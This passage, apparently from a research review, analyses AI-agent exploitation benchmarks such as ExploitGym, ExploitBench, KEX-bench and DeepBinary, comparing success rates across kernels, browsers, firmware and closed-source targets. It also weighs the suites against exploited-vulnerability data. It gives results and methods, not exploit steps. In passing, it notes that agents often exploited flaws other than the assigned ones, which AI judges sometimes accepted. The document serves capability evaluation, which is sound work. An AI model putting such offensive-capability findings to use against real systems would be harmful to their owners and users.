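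The best evidence on how agents cope comes from *ReproBench*, whose team scored the stages of each attempt separately. Taking each model's best of three attempts, agents averaged 13.9 out of 15 for gathering information but 3.7 out of 20 for getting the firmware's service to run. The failures across all 450 runs had these main causes:

| What went wrong | Runs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The agent built a simulation of the flaw | 204 | 45.3% |
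| It found the right program but couldn't run it | 93 | 20.7% |
| It didn't obtain the right firmware | 75 | 16.7% |
| It couldn't unpack the firmware correctly | 36 | 8.0% |
| The test environment failed | 15 | 3.3% |

Agents did much better once the firmware was running. They earned nearly full marks for running it in 11 of the 150 model-vulnerability pairs, and triggered the real flaw in eight of those. The sample is tiny, and the 11 may have been easy cases in other ways, but the result suggests that the overall success rate is low mostly because the target is hard to set up.

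Most of the successful runs also had targets that were easier to get running. Of the sixteen runs that triggered a real flaw, six involved a Xiaomi router with the same type of processor as the test machine, so no emulation was necessary, and six used a version of MikroTik's router software made for virtual machines. Only the other four got firmware running by supplying substitutes for missing parts of the device's environment.

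The test machine had an ARM processor, so the Xiaomi firmware could run directly. On a typical Intel or AMD server, those six runs would have needed emulation too. The host computer can therefore change a firmware score even when the agent and the vulnerabilities stay the same.

Some failures had more to do with the agents' persistence than with hardware. One Xiaomi image was available to download, but agents checked in only one of 15 runs. In the other 14, they assumed it was unavailable and built simulations. In another case, a manufacturer had encrypted the firmware, and agents used the right tool to unpack it in only four of 15 runs. Better agents could overcome such obstacles even if emulators don't improve.

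The selection of vulnerabilities had already removed many hard cases. The team chose 30 from a pool of 696, and required each to have obtainable firmware and plenty of public information. It split the set evenly among buffer overflows, command injections and authentication bypasses. Of the 20 in the first two groups, 14 are in routers. The set is therefore a useful test of setting up network devices, but a weak sample of firmware in general.

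A team could instead prepare the firmware first and give agents a running device to attack. This would separate skill at attacking from skill at setting up. But the suite would then contain only devices the team could emulate, much as collections of rebuilt web CVEs contain only applications someone could install.

### Closed-source software

Without source code, a benchmark team can't compile a sanitizer into the program or look up the change that fixed a bug. The team may also be unable to get the old version or share it legally.

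*CyberBinGym* (Wijayadi, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) imitates part of this situation with open-source software. Its 100 tasks cover 53 projects and are based on CyberGym and related OSS-Fuzz data. Agents receive the vulnerable and fixed programs only in compiled form, without function names or debugging information. They must find the flaw by comparing the two, as an attacker might after a software supplier releases an update.

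To build the tasks, the team recompiled old versions without sanitizers and removed anything that might reveal the bug, such as crash reports and build logs. For grading, it kept separate copies with sanitizers, hidden from the agents. Of the rebuilt pairs, 604 passed the checks, and the team chose 100 of them to get a mix of bug types and difficulty.

Making the hidden copies requires the source code, so the method wouldn't work for a commercial product whose maker keeps the code private. The projects are much like CyberGym's, with programs for images, documents, compression and encryption. All six groups of bugs concern memory. CyberBinGym therefore differs from CyberGym more in what the agent is told about the software than in the kind of software it attacks.

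DeepBinary, a benchmark by Kim and colleagues, uses real closed-source targets. It covers 12 parts of the Windows kernel, including the file system, networking and graphics. Like KEX-bench, it uses one virtual machine for the target and another for a debugger. Some researchers worked on both benchmarks. Agents look for any bug they can find and submit a program that crashes the kernel, along with an explanation.

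Windows has a partial substitute for a sanitizer, a built-in tool called Driver Verifier that monitors kernel drivers and stops the system when one does something illegal. DeepBinary's grader runs each submission on four fresh pairs of machines, normally two with this tool and two without. A language model then decides whether the submitted explanation matches the crash and whether the bug is new. DeepBinary requires every bug to cause a crash, so it still misses flaws that break a permission rule without crashing the system.

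DeepBinary's compiled programs are only somewhat larger than CyberBinGym's, with about 3,300 functions in a typical target compared with 2,794. Much of the extra cost comes from running and checking Windows. The team's 204 test runs took 4,119 agent-hours and $53,500 in model fees, or about 20 hours and $262 each.

Kim and colleagues also collected past bugs without source code. Their system compares the kernel files before and after each Windows update, and an AI agent identifies which changes fixed a vulnerability. After checking the results by hand, the team had 228 fixed bugs, each with the date of its fix. DeepBinary uses them to test whether a model might have learned about a bug during training. A similar list could supply the tasks for a future suite of known Windows flaws.

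Windows is probably one of the easier closed-source products to study. Microsoft publishes regular updates, a kernel debugger and symbol files, which name the functions in a compiled program. When Kim and colleagues withheld the symbols, one model found 37% fewer bugs. Many other vendors publish none of this, so results on Windows may overstate how well agents would do on less documented products.

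Other work confirms that agents can find flaws in commercial off-the-shelf (COTS) software. *Agentic Vulnerability Reasoning on COTS Binaries* (2026) reports 39 previously unknown vulnerabilities, 31 in Windows services and eight in kernel drivers. The study looked at how to find new bugs rather than testing agents on a fixed set of past CVEs, so the count doesn't give a success rate. It also adds no evidence about products from suppliers other than Microsoft.

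SRE-Bench uses no commercial software. In *The Next Challenge for Agentic Cybersecurity* (2026), Kim and colleagues describe how agents answer questions about private programs written from scratch for the benchmark, so a model can't remember the answers. They treat the analysis of compiled programs as a missing link between tests on source code and wider security work. But the programs don't contain published CVEs, and an agent can answer correctly without attacking anything.

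### Impossible, costly or untested

The reasons for these gaps affect how quickly they are likely to close. Some targets can't run in an ordinary Linux container at all, while others can but take a lot of time, storage or legal permission:

| Target | Can an ordinary Linux container run it? | What a suite needs | What the suites above leave out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linux kernel | No | A virtual machine for each attempt | Phone kernels and most specialised hardware |
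| Windows kernel | No | Virtual machines and licensed copies of Windows | Flaws that cause no memory error or crash |
| JavaScript engine | Yes | Large builds and usable triggering inputs | The rest of the browser |
| Android app | No | An emulator, a server and checks for each app | Most commercial apps and the phone's own system |
| Firmware | Sometimes | The right image and substitutes for device hardware | Ready-made tasks that start with a running device |
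| Closed-source Linux program | Often | Old versions and permission to use them | Commercial products |

The last column covers only the suites described here. Private or less visible public tests may exist, including for whole browsers and iOS.

Running Linux kernels in virtual machines is now a solved problem, so the number of kernel tasks could grow quickly. Licensing and custom checks are harder to automate. Software that runs only on its supplier's servers is the hardest case, because normally only the supplier could provide the vulnerable version.

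The teams acknowledge several of these gaps. In May 2026, Wang and colleagues wrote that ExploitGym's tasks don't cover "the full space of exploitation targets, such as Windows, iOS, and Android". By November, KEX-bench and DeepBinary had covered parts of Windows and MobileCybench had covered some Android apps, but none of these suites included iOS. Jang and colleagues list browsers, firmware and hypervisors as outside KEX-bench's scope. Hypervisors run virtual machines and keep customers separate on shared cloud servers. Testing escape from a hypervisor would need another layer of isolation around it, because the usual safety barrier would be the target.

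## Whether success on one kind of target predicts success on another

The skew in these suites would hardly matter if agents did equally well on every kind of target, because a score on C libraries would also apply to kernels, phones and firmware. An agent that scored 20% on libraries would score about 20% on kernels. Even when success rates differ between targets, rankings can stay the same, with the better agent on libraries also being the better one on kernels. Rankings are enough for choosing between two models, but estimating how many real flaws an agent could exploit requires success rates that hold across targets.

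### The same agents on three targets

ExploitGym gives the most direct evidence. Its agents had the same goal and the same two hours per task whether they were attacking userspace programs, the V8 JavaScript engine or the Linux kernel. In the main test, Wang and colleagues switched the standard defences off and gave each agent one attempt per task:

| Model | Userspace (520 tasks) | V8 (185) | Linux kernel (193) |
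|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 107 (20.6%) | 38 (20.5%) | 12 (6.2%) |
| GPT-5.5 | 71 (13.7%) | 27 (14.6%) | 22 (11.4%) |
| GPT-5.4 | 38 (7.3%) | 15 (8.1%) | 1 (0.5%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 (2.3%) | 2 (1.1%) | 1 (0.5%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 10 (1.9%) | 2 (1.1%) | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 (0.8%) | 3 (1.6%) | 0 |
| GLM-5.1 | 4 (0.8%) | 0 | 0 |

Wang and colleagues describe V8 as substantially harder than userspace. The success counts fit that description, but the three strongest models had about the same success rate on both. Applying Mythos Preview's userspace rate to the V8 targets gives 38 successes, the number it achieved. The same calculation gives 25 for GPT-5.5, which solved 27, and 14 for GPT-5.4, which solved 15.

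The calculation predicts kernel successes poorly. It gives 40 for Mythos Preview, which had 12, and 14 for GPT-5.4, which had one. Only GPT-5.5 came close, with 22 successes against a predicted 26.

Wang and colleagues give several reasons why kernels are hard targets. All the programs on a machine share the kernel's memory, so its layout is difficult to predict. Many kernel bugs also depend on timing, and a kernel crash leaves little evidence of what went wrong. But every agent faces these obstacles, so they explain a general drop in success rates but not why GPT-5.5's rate barely fell.

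The agents tended to solve the same tasks. Mythos Preview solved 91 of the 120 tasks that GPT-5.5 solved, but would have solved only about 21 of them if their successes had been unrelated. A score therefore depends heavily on how many easy bugs the suite contains, and two target types can have different success rates just because the team found easier bugs for one of them.

### How firm the kernel result is

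GPT-5.5 beats the other model on kernels but trails it on the other two targets. If the two models had attempted separate sets of tasks, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as 22 to 12 about 7% of the time.

However, both models attempted the same 193 tasks, so a paired test would be better. This compares the number of tasks that only one model solved with the number that only the other solved. Wang and colleagues report the overlap for the whole suite but not for each target, so the probability of a gap at least this large arising by chance can only be given as a range. It is about 12% if the two models solved entirely different kernel tasks, and 0.2% if GPT-5.5 solved all 12 of Mythos Preview's tasks. It falls below the usual 5% threshold if they share at least seven tasks, which is also the number the overlap in the whole suite would suggest. The reversal is probably real,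 but the evidence is borderline.

There is stronger evidence that the two models have different strengths. Mythos Preview's success rate was 70% lower on kernels than in userspace, while GPT-5.5's was about 17% lower. If all the results were independent, chance would produce a gap this large between the models about once in 200 times.

Some of the difference may come from the set-up rather than the models. Mythos Preview ran in Anthropic's Claude Code with an extra file of instructions, while GPT-5.5 ran in OpenAI's Codex with the standard prompt. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a single set of instructions may favour one model.

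The time limit may also have mattered. When Wang and colleagues gave Mythos Preview six hours per task, it kept solving new ones well past two hours. These runs and similar ones for Opus 4.6 raised the number of tasks solved by at least one agent from 190 to 239. There is no published breakdown of the extra successes by target, so Mythos Preview may be slower on kernels rather than less able.

The grading also differed slightly, because two AI judges checked most models' successes but only a Claude-based judge checked Mythos Preview's. In an audit of 58 attempts, that judge wrongly accepted two exploits that used an unrelated bug, while the GPT-5.5-based judge agreed with the human reviewers every time. Using only the Claude-based judge would tend to raise Mythos Preview's score, so it can't explain the low kernel result.

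The size of Mythos Preview's overall lead also depends on what counts as success. Mythos Preview captured the secret value in 226 tasks and GPT-5.5 in 210, but both often used a flaw other than the assigned one. Counting every captured secret would cut Mythos Preview's lead from 37 tasks to 16.

### What changes when the defences are on

Wang and colleagues then re-ran each model's solved tasks with standard defences switched on:

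| Model | Userspace | V8 | Linux kernel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 107 → 25 | 38 → 17 | 12 → 3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 71 → 10 | 27 → 3 | 22 → 8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 38 → 2 | 15 → 0 | 1 → 1 |

The other four models solved none. Some of the drop is probably bad luck, because each task got only one new attempt and an agent that succeeded once might have failed the second time even with the defences off.

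With defences on, the close match between userspace and V8 disappears: Mythos Preview succeeded on 4.8% of all userspace tasks and 9.2% of all V8 tasks. Its lead over GPT-5.5 on V8 also grew, from 38 tasks against 27 with defences off to 17 against 3 with them on. A test with defences off would therefore have understated the difference between the two models on a hardened browser engine. Each target has its own defences, so the figures don't show whether userspace programs are harder to attack in general or just have more effective defences in this suite.

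Within V8, agents succeeded more often on bugs that people had reported than on those found by Google's fuzzing service. Wang and colleagues don't publish the rates, but they explain that human-reported bugs tend to be more severe and more clearly exploitable, while many crashes found by fuzzing are shallow. A V8 set built only from fuzzing would therefore have had a lower success rate and matched userspace less closely, so part of the match comes from how the team selected bugs.

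### Bug classes within one engine

ExploitBench keeps the program constant, since all 41 of its bugs are in V8. It also leaves the defences on and records how far each agent gets. Lee and Brumley counted the best result from three attempts per bug:

| Model | Triggered the bug | Gained some control inside the engine | Got past the heap sandbox | Ran its own code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 37 | 35 | 21 | 18 |
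| GPT-5.5 | 27 | 13 | 2 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 24 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 16 | 0 | 0 |

The class of bug strongly predicted how far the eight public models tested got. These did not include Mythos Preview, which wasn't publicly available at the time. Several models gained some control inside the engine through bugs in WebAssembly, a compact format for compiled programs that run in a browser. None did so through bugs in the JIT compiler, which turns frequently used JavaScript into machine code while it runs. Lee and Brumley suggest that an agent can understand a typical WebAssembly bug from a small area of code, while a JIT bug requires following several stages of optimisation and their timing.

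Mythos Preview ran its own code by exploiting 18 bugs, of which six were in WebAssembly, three were in the JIT-compiler family and nine came from a group of older bugs. Lee and Brumley conclude that bug class matters much less once a model can reliably get past the sandbox. This is plausible, but half of the successes come from a group defined by age rather than class. The other nine show that Mythos Preview can succeed in both classes, but they don't show that it succeeds equally often in each.

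Results on one program also can't show that a strong model does equally well on others. Mythos Preview did much worse on kernels in ExploitGym. A strong model may know V8 well enough to handle many kinds of V8 bug without knowing another target as well.

Small changes in the set-up affected scores almost as much as bug class did. In a separate test, Lee and Brumley's software sent agents reminders during a run, such as a prompt to submit what they had so far. With the reminders, GPT-5.5 gained some control inside the engine through 22 bugs, up from 13, while Gemini 3.1 Pro did so through 8, down from 16. If agents run under different set-ups on two targets, their scores may therefore differ for reasons unrelated to the targets.

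### Linux and Windows kernels

KEX-bench has one of the largest gaps between targets. The strongest combination, Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code, solved 14 of 25 Linux tasks but only one of 20 Windows tasks when it had no PoC to start from. The table includes the totals for all 11 combinations of model and agent software that Jang and colleagues tested:

| | Linux, no PoC | Windows, no PoC | Linux, with PoC | Windows, with PoC |
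|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 14 of 25 | 1 of 20 | 23 of 25 | 8 of 20 |
| GPT-5.4 in Codex | 5 of 25 | 1 of 20 | 12 of 25 | 7 of 20 |
| All 11 combinations | 12.4% | 1.4% | 29.1% | 15.0% |

The gap is much too large to be chance, but Jang and colleagues warn against attributing it to the operating system. The Windows tasks had a goal that no Linux task shared. Windows agents also worked from compiled code instead of source, used different debugging tools and could make up to 300 tool calls, compared with 200 on Linux. Because all of these differences were present at once, the results can't show which one made the Windows tasks harder.

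Without a PoC, Opus 4.6 crashed the kernel in 21 of the 25 Linux tasks but only five of the 20 Windows tasks, so on Windows it usually failed before it had anything to exploit. Supplying a PoC removes much of that early work, and it reduced Linux's advantage across all combinations from about 9:1 to 2:1. We would expect this if missing source code made the Windows bugs harder to find and trigger, but it isn't proof, because the Linux and Windows tasks still had different goals.

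Repeated attempts also helped more on Linux than on Windows. Jang and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 with a PoC five more times on each system, using a revised prompt for Windows. It solved an average of 40.8% of the Linux tasks and 24.0% of the Windows tasks per run. Across the five runs, it solved 21 of the 25 Linux tasks at least once, compared with seven of the 20 Windows tasks.

The software around the model also made a larger difference on Linux than on Windows. With a PoC, Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 19 Linux tasks in Claude Code but 10 in OpenCode, an open-source alternative. On Windows, it solved five in Claude Code and six in OpenCode. Whether a skill carries over may therefore depend on this software as well as the model.

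A stronger model can exploit some Windows kernel flaws. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview security patches and asked it to build exploits for the flaws they fixed. It succeeded with 8 of 21 Windows kernel patches (38%), without source code, and gained full control of the system each time. On Firefox it succeeded with 8 of 18 patches (44%). The similar rates suggest that a strong agent can overcome much of the disadvantage of missing source code. Both rates are far higher than Mythos Preview's 6.2% on ExploitGym's Linux kernel tasks. The tests used different bugs and working conditions, so knowing only that a target is a kernel does little to predict an agent's success rate.

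### Programming languages and weakness types

Most of the evidence on languages comes from benchmarks that test repair or detection. These benchmarks can show whether an agent's understanding of code, which an attacker also needs, carries over from one language to another, but not whether the agent could complete an attack.

On LiveCVEBench, the repair suite, Luo and colleagues found moderate differences between languages. They then tested whether the mix of weakness types could explain them. For each language, they calculated an expected success rate by combining the average rate for each weakness type with how common that type was in the language:

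| Language | Actual repair rate | Expected from weakness types |
|---|---|---|
| JavaScript | 31.4% | 28.9% |
| PHP | 30.7% | 29.7% |
| Python | 23.6% | 21.3% |
| C | 23.4% | 23.7% |

The close match suggests that language matters little once weakness type is known, but the calculation is partly circular. Many weakness types occur mostly in one language, as memory bugs do in C, so their averages come mainly from that language. C would therefore match its expected rate fairly well even if the language itself made the targets difficult.

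Comparing the same weakness in two languages would avoid this, and Luo and colleagues report large differences. Agents repaired flaws that make a server send forbidden requests 85.3% of the time in Python and never in PHP. For command injection, the rates were 67.6% in JavaScript and 5.9% in Python. But the suite has only three forbidden-request tasks and six command-injection tasks. Each percentage is what the 34 combinations of agent and model would produce on a single task (29, 0, 23 and 2 successes), so the differences may reflect four particular bugs more than the languages.

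Repair rates varied more between weakness types than between languages. The average ranged from 10.8% for code injection to 46.6% for command injection. Although these two types sound closely related, the rate for one would have been a poor predictor of the rate for the other.

On HoF-Bench, which measures detection, the language result is the opposite. When given a short, automatically written briefing about the code, the median model found 81% of the JavaScript flaws, 63% of the PHP flaws and 31% of the C flaws. The order was the same for authentication and authorisation flaws, where an average of 8.1 of the ten models found each JavaScript flaw, compared with 5.8 for PHP and 3.0 for C. Simecek and colleagues calculate that language explains more than twice as much of the variation as weakness class.

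The suite has only eight projects, so the effect of language is hard to separate from the effect of the project. Models also found fewer flaws when there was more source code to read, even among the C cases. The result is good evidence that small models struggle with large C infrastructure projects, but weaker evidence that they struggle with C itself. Simecek and colleagues used only small, inexpensive models for detection, so the gap may be narrower for stronger ones.

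The best evidence that skill carries over comes from a training experiment, in which the researchers changed one thing and measured its effect instead of comparing tasks that differed in many ways. Luo and colleagues trained the model Qwen3-32B on recorded repairs of flaws in Python, JavaScript and Go. It then repaired nearly ten times as many PHP flaws as before, and its successes in C rose from none to six, though neither language was in the training tasks.

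The trained model also took 58 steps per task on average instead of 16, explored more of the code and tested its fixes. These habits help in any language, which probably explains why the improvement spread so widely. They may help less when a target requires specialised knowledge, such as a kernel's memory layout, or requires tools the agent doesn't have. The experiment is evidence that improvement carries over between languages, but it doesn't test carry-over to browsers, phones or firmware, because all the training and test tasks ran in Linux containers.

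### Why CyberGym and ExploitGym scores don't test this

Tech Jacks Solutions, a website that cites the model's system card, reports that Mythos Preview scored 83.1% on CyberGym. The model scored only 17.5% on ExploitGym. The drop could mean that skill with libraries doesn't carry over to browsers and kernels.

However, Mythos Preview scored only 20.6% on ExploitGym's userspace tasks alone, and most of those tasks come from CyberGym's collection. Nearly all of the drop therefore appears without a change in target type. The benchmarks differ in their goal, which is to crash a program in CyberGym and to run unauthorised code in ExploitGym.

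The two kernel suites show the same problem. Claude Opus 4.6 solved one of ExploitGym's 193 Linux kernel tasks (0.5%) but 23 of KEX-bench's 25 tasks with a PoC (92%). The suites may share some vulnerabilities, but KEX-bench requires only one component of an attack. Changing the goal can alter a score far more than changing the target does in any of the results above.

A clean test would change only the target and keep the agent, goal, information, time and level of defence the same. It would also select the bugs for each target by the same rule. ExploitGym comes closest, but its kernel, V8 and userspace bugs came from different sources.

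Two models with similar scores on an easy suite may also differ widely on harder targets. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, writes that scores were close to the maximum on many of the benchmarks first used to compare GPT-5.5 with Mythos Preview. Mythos Preview was much better at developing exploits, but the difference was barely visible until the models were tested on ExploitBench and ExploitGym. Anthropic says that when it released Mythos Preview, no public exploitation benchmark was hard enough to measure what the model could do.

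### Whether newer models have narrowed the gaps

Scores have risen since these tests, but there is little evidence on whether the gaps between targets have closed. The comparison site LLM Stats lists Claude Fable 5 at 78% on Lee and Brumley's benchmark. If that is the share of bugs the model exploited to run its own code, it solved 32 of 41, up from Mythos Preview's 18. At that level, no large class of V8 bugs could be entirely beyond the model. But the site gives no breakdown by bug class, and the figure does not measure performance on kernels.

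The newest detailed results concern repair. *CWE-bench*, published in November 2026, tested 11 recent agents on 250 tasks in eight languages. Its team inserted new vulnerabilities into real projects and asked the agents to find and fix them without being told what was wrong. Four agents finished within three percentage points of one another, led by Claude Opus 5.5 with 67.1%. The top scores in each language were also fairly close:

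| Language | Best agent | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| C and C++ | Claude Opus 5.5 | 75.0% |
| Go | Muse Wonder | 69.0% |
| JavaScript and TypeScript | Claude Opus 5.5 | 65.3% |
| Java | Claude Opus 5.5 | 62.5% |
| Python | Muse Wonder and GPT-6 Astra | 58.6% |

C and C++ have the highest top score here, although C was by far the hardest language for the small models in HoF-Bench. The tasks differ too much to credit the difference to better models. Still, these results show that C isn't always the hardest language for an agent, so a high score on C doesn't mean that an agent would do even better on Python.

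The best agent's score also varied by weakness class, from 58.3% for flaws in handling requests and trust between systems to 79.5% for flaws in cryptography and secrets. Each of the four leading agents came first in at least one class. *CWE-bench* warns that a benchmark with only a few classes could therefore rank agents differently from a broader one.

The warning is reasonable, but these rankings are weak evidence for it. Each class has only 17 to 40 tasks, so one agent's score in a class has a margin of error of roughly 13 to 19 points either way. Four agents have such similar overall scores that chance alone would put different ones on top in different classes. The variation in difficulty between classes is more useful for interpreting a score, because it affects the average across all agents as well as the leader's score. The average agent scored below 47% in each of the two hardest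 classes, one of which is authentication and sessions, which memory-bug suites such as CyberGym don't test.

The most useful new evidence on attacks would be the current models' ExploitGym results, broken down by target. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 did about as well on V8 as in userspace with the defences off, so a model's userspace score may be a fair first guess at its score on a similar test of a JavaScript engine. The two models' kernel results went in different directions, and a newer model could follow either pattern.

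## Comparing a suite with the vulnerabilities attackers use

Agents succeed at different rates on different targets, so a suite's overall score depends on its mix of targets. To estimate the score for another mix, a reader has to choose a reference population, find out what it contains and recalculate.

### Choosing a reference population

The best population of vulnerabilities to compare a suite with depends on the question. A hospital deciding how quickly to patch should look at flaws in the products it runs. Someone estimating how much AI could help spies might look at zero-days, which are flaws that attackers exploit before a patch is available. (CVE-Bench instead uses "zero-day" for tests in which the agent gets no description of the flaw.) Predicting how many of next year's CVEs an agent could exploit requires data on all published CVEs, although attackers will never use most of them.

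Few readers have a list of their own, so most comparisons rely on public ones:

| Population | Size | How a flaw gets in |
|---|---|---|
| All published CVEs | More than 100,000 in 2026 by mid-November | An authorised organisation publishes a record |
| Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalogue | 1,726 entries on 26 September 2026 | The US cybersecurity agency, CISA, has evidence that attackers have used it |
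| Google's yearly zero-day count | 90 in 2025 | Google learns that attackers used it before a patch was public |

The size of the KEV catalogue comes from GCVE's *Known Exploited Vulnerability Catalogs*, a web page that compares several such lists. *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026) reports Google's count.

The number of published CVEs has more than doubled in a year. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the security company VulnCheck had counted 100,222 for 2026 by 13 November. Another tracker, CVE.ICU, had 97,664 the next morning, compared with 48,150 for all of 2025. A VulnCheck researcher attributes most of the growth to people using AI to search for flaws.

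VulnCheck estimates that attackers use only about 1.4% of published vulnerabilities. *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (Poireault, 2026) reports that they used 14 of 1,061 flaws found with AI, or 1.3%, in the first half of 2026. A suite could therefore match the mix of published CVEs and still contain almost no vulnerabilities that attackers use.

### Bug classes

MITRE, the non-profit that maintains the CWE list, ranks the most dangerous types of weakness every year. Its latest ranking, from December 2025, covers 39,080 CVEs published between June 2024 and June 2025 (*2025 CWE Top 25 Key Insights*). MITRE also ranked the weaknesses behind 182 CVEs in the KEV catalogue from about the same period (*2025 CWE Top 10 KEV Weaknesses List Insights*). Both rankings combine how common a weakness is with the average severity of its CVEs.

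| Weakness | Rank among all CVEs | Rank among exploited CVEs |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-site scripting | 1 | 10 |
| SQL injection | 2 | Below 10 |
| Cross-site request forgery (tricking a user's browser into sending a request) | 3 | Below 10 |
| Missing authorisation | 4 | Below 10 |
| Out-of-bounds write | 5 | 3 |
| Path traversal (reaching files outside the intended folder) | 6 | 6 |
| Use after free (using memory the program has already released) | 7 | 2 |
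| Out-of-bounds read | 8 | Below 10 |
| Operating-system command injection | 9 | 1 |
| Code injection | 10 | 7 |
| Deserialisation of untrusted data (rebuilding program objects from an attacker's input) | 15 | 5 |
| Heap buffer overflow | 16 | 9 |
| Missing authentication | 21 | 4 |
| Authentication bypass by another route | Below 25 | 8 |

Three of the top four weaknesses among all CVEs are missing from the top ten for exploited ones. MITRE suggests this may be because scanning tools find some flaws easily, which raises the number of reports, while attackers prefer flaws that are easy to exploit and give them something valuable, such as the ability to run code. Command injection often lets them run code without the difficult work that a memory bug requires.

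A bug class can rank high and still account for a small share of vulnerabilities. Cross-site request forgery ranks third among all CVEs, but its 1,750 records make up only about 4.5% of MITRE's dataset.

Google's zero-day data has a different mix of bug types again. Charrier and colleagues attribute roughly 35% of the zero-days to memory bugs, particularly use-after-free and out-of-bounds writes. Use-after-free bugs were common in browsers and operating-system kernels. In business products, attackers more often used command injection and deserialisation bugs, which can let them run code reliably without corrupting memory.

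How skewed CyberGym looks depends on which vulnerabilities it is compared with. Nearly all its tasks are memory bugs, a share about 65 percentage points higher than among Google's zero-days, but at most 30 points higher than the "more than 70%" that the CyberGym paper cites for high-severity flaws. CVE-Bench is skewed the other way compared with the zero-days. Only one of its 40 tasks (2.5%) is clearly a memory bug, which puts its share about 32 points lower than theirs.

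A combined suite weighted one-third to CyberGym and two-thirds to CVE-Bench would almost exactly match the share of memory bugs among the vulnerabilities attackers use. But it would still include no bugs in phones, Windows or network appliances.

CyberGym's memory bugs also differ in kind from the ones attackers exploit. Its most common crash type is a read past the end of a heap block, at 30.4% of tasks. In MITRE's top ten for exploited CVEs, out-of-bounds writes rank third and out-of-bounds reads don't appear. The difference is probably real, but its size is uncertain because crash types record only the first error.

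For web suites, the comparison on SQL injection also depends on which list of vulnerabilities is used. Nine of CVE-Bench's 40 reference attacks read the database, which fits a list where SQL injection ranks second better than one where it falls outside the top ten. The choice of list matters in the same way for cross-site scripting, the NAACL suite's largest category.

### Vendors and target types

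The lists of exploited flaws contain many more products from large companies than the suites do:

| | KEV catalogue, May 2026 | Google's zero-days, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 370 of 1,590 (23%) | 25 of 90 (28%) |
| Apple | 93 (6%) | 8 (9%) |
| Phones | At least 2% | 15 (17%) |
| Network and security equipment | About 12% from five large makers | 21 (23%) |

The rows overlap, because an iPhone flaw counts under both Apple and phones. The KEV figures for Microsoft and Apple come from *Vulnerabilities & Known Exploited Vulnerabilities*, a page that tracks the catalogue. Its counts for Cisco, Ivanti, D-Link, Fortinet and Citrix add up to 197 entries, although some concern other products, such as Ivanti's phone-management software. The zero-day figures for Microsoft and Apple come from *Google*, a SecurityWeek news report.

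The KEV share for phones is a minimum. It includes 16 Android entries and 24 Apple entries that name iOS, but many other Apple flaws affect several kinds of device.

Shares of all published CVEs are harder to find, because MITRE's ranking groups them by type of weakness. Microsoft usually publishes a little over 1,000 CVEs a year, which would be 2% or 3% of the 2025 total. Its share of both lists of exploited flaws is therefore about ten times as large. Epoch AI's online data explorer, *Cyber vulnerabilities*, breaks CVEs down by the organisation that reported them. This can give a rough figure for companies that report their own flaws, such as Microsoft and Apple, but not for phones or network appliances as a group.

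Network devices seem to account for a substantial part of the recent growth in CVEs. *Google* (Greig, 2026), a report on the company's figures for January to August, names the router-firmware maker Totolink and the software company Oracle among a handful of vendors behind many of the year's disclosures. WordPress plugins, the other large source, account for roughly one CVE in five. A suite meant to represent all published CVEs should therefore contain both router firmware and web applications, but most have web applications and no router firmware.

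The KEV catalogue has also shifted towards network equipment. By late November 2026, according to 0dayNews' *Vendor Exploitation Scorecard*, CISA had added these numbers of flaws:

| Maker | Last 12 months | All time |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 42 | 392 |
| Cisco | 23 | 104 |
| Apple | 11 | 96 |
| Google | 11 | 77 |
| Fortinet | 10 | 32 |
| Linux kernel | 9 | 32 |
| Ivanti | 8 | 38 |
| Citrix | 6 | 27 |
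| SonicWall | 6 | 20 |
| Check Point | 5 | 6 |

Cisco, Fortinet, Ivanti, Citrix, SonicWall and Check Point together had 58 additions to the catalogue in the last 12 months, more than Microsoft. Since the catalogue began, they have had 227 to Microsoft's 392. The mix can change quickly. For calendar year 2025, heise's *CISA catalog of attacked vulnerabilities grew by 20 percent in 2025* lists only eight Cisco flaws.

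The all-time totals also include software that hardly anyone should still be running. Internet Explorer accounts for 36 of Microsoft's 392 entries, and Flash Player for 33 of Adobe's 83. Entries from the last 12 months are a better guide to current attacks, although there are few for each maker.

CyberGym, CVE-Bench and ExploitGym contain no Windows, iPhone or Android tasks and no network appliances. Some of CyberGym's libraries are components of such products, but attacking a library in a test program differs from attacking it inside a locked-down phone. The newer Windows, Android and firmware suites cover some of these targets, but their tasks range from finding new bugs to recreating old ones, so we can't simply add their scores to an exploitation score.

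Comparing only bug classes can hide this gap. Charrier and colleagues found that SQL and command injection were common in web-facing business appliances, and CVE-Bench tests similar attacks. But its agents attack open-source applications on ordinary Linux servers, while an appliance usually runs the maker's own closed-source software, which an outsider may have no easy way to inspect.

ExploitGym contains two targets that attackers value. The V8 JavaScript engine accounts for 40 of Google's 77 KEV entries, and the Linux kernel has 32 entries. Each makes up about 2% of the KEV catalogue but about 21% of ExploitGym. This overrepresentation helps in comparing how well agents attack those two targets, because it provides more tasks.

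CVE-Bench also includes software that attackers target. CISA's *Known Exploited Vulnerabilities Catalog* lists WordPress and Zabbix as vendors, and both appear in the suite. In May 2026, the agency added a flaw in LiteLLM, a Python program that connects applications to AI models. This is a single case, but it shows that attackers have started to exploit flaws in the kind of AI tool that makes up much of the Python software in CVE-Bench.

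### Severity and age

CVE-Bench accepts only flaws with a severity score of at least 9. According to GCVE, just 35% of the entries in the KEV catalogue score that high, so this rule alone excludes almost two-thirds of the flaws that CISA knows attackers have used.

Attackers have good reasons to use less severe flaws. Someone who already has a foothold on a computer may need only a flaw that raises their privileges, and such flaws usually get lower severity scores because an outsider can't reach them directly. A suite chosen by severity will have too few of them.

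Attackers also use old flaws. SecurityWeek reports that 94 of the flaws CISA added to the catalogue in 2025 had been disclosed in 2024 or earlier. The catalogue grew by about 20% that year, to more than 1,480 entries. That implies roughly 250 additions, so nearly two in five were old. The oldest was a Microsoft Office flaw from 2007.

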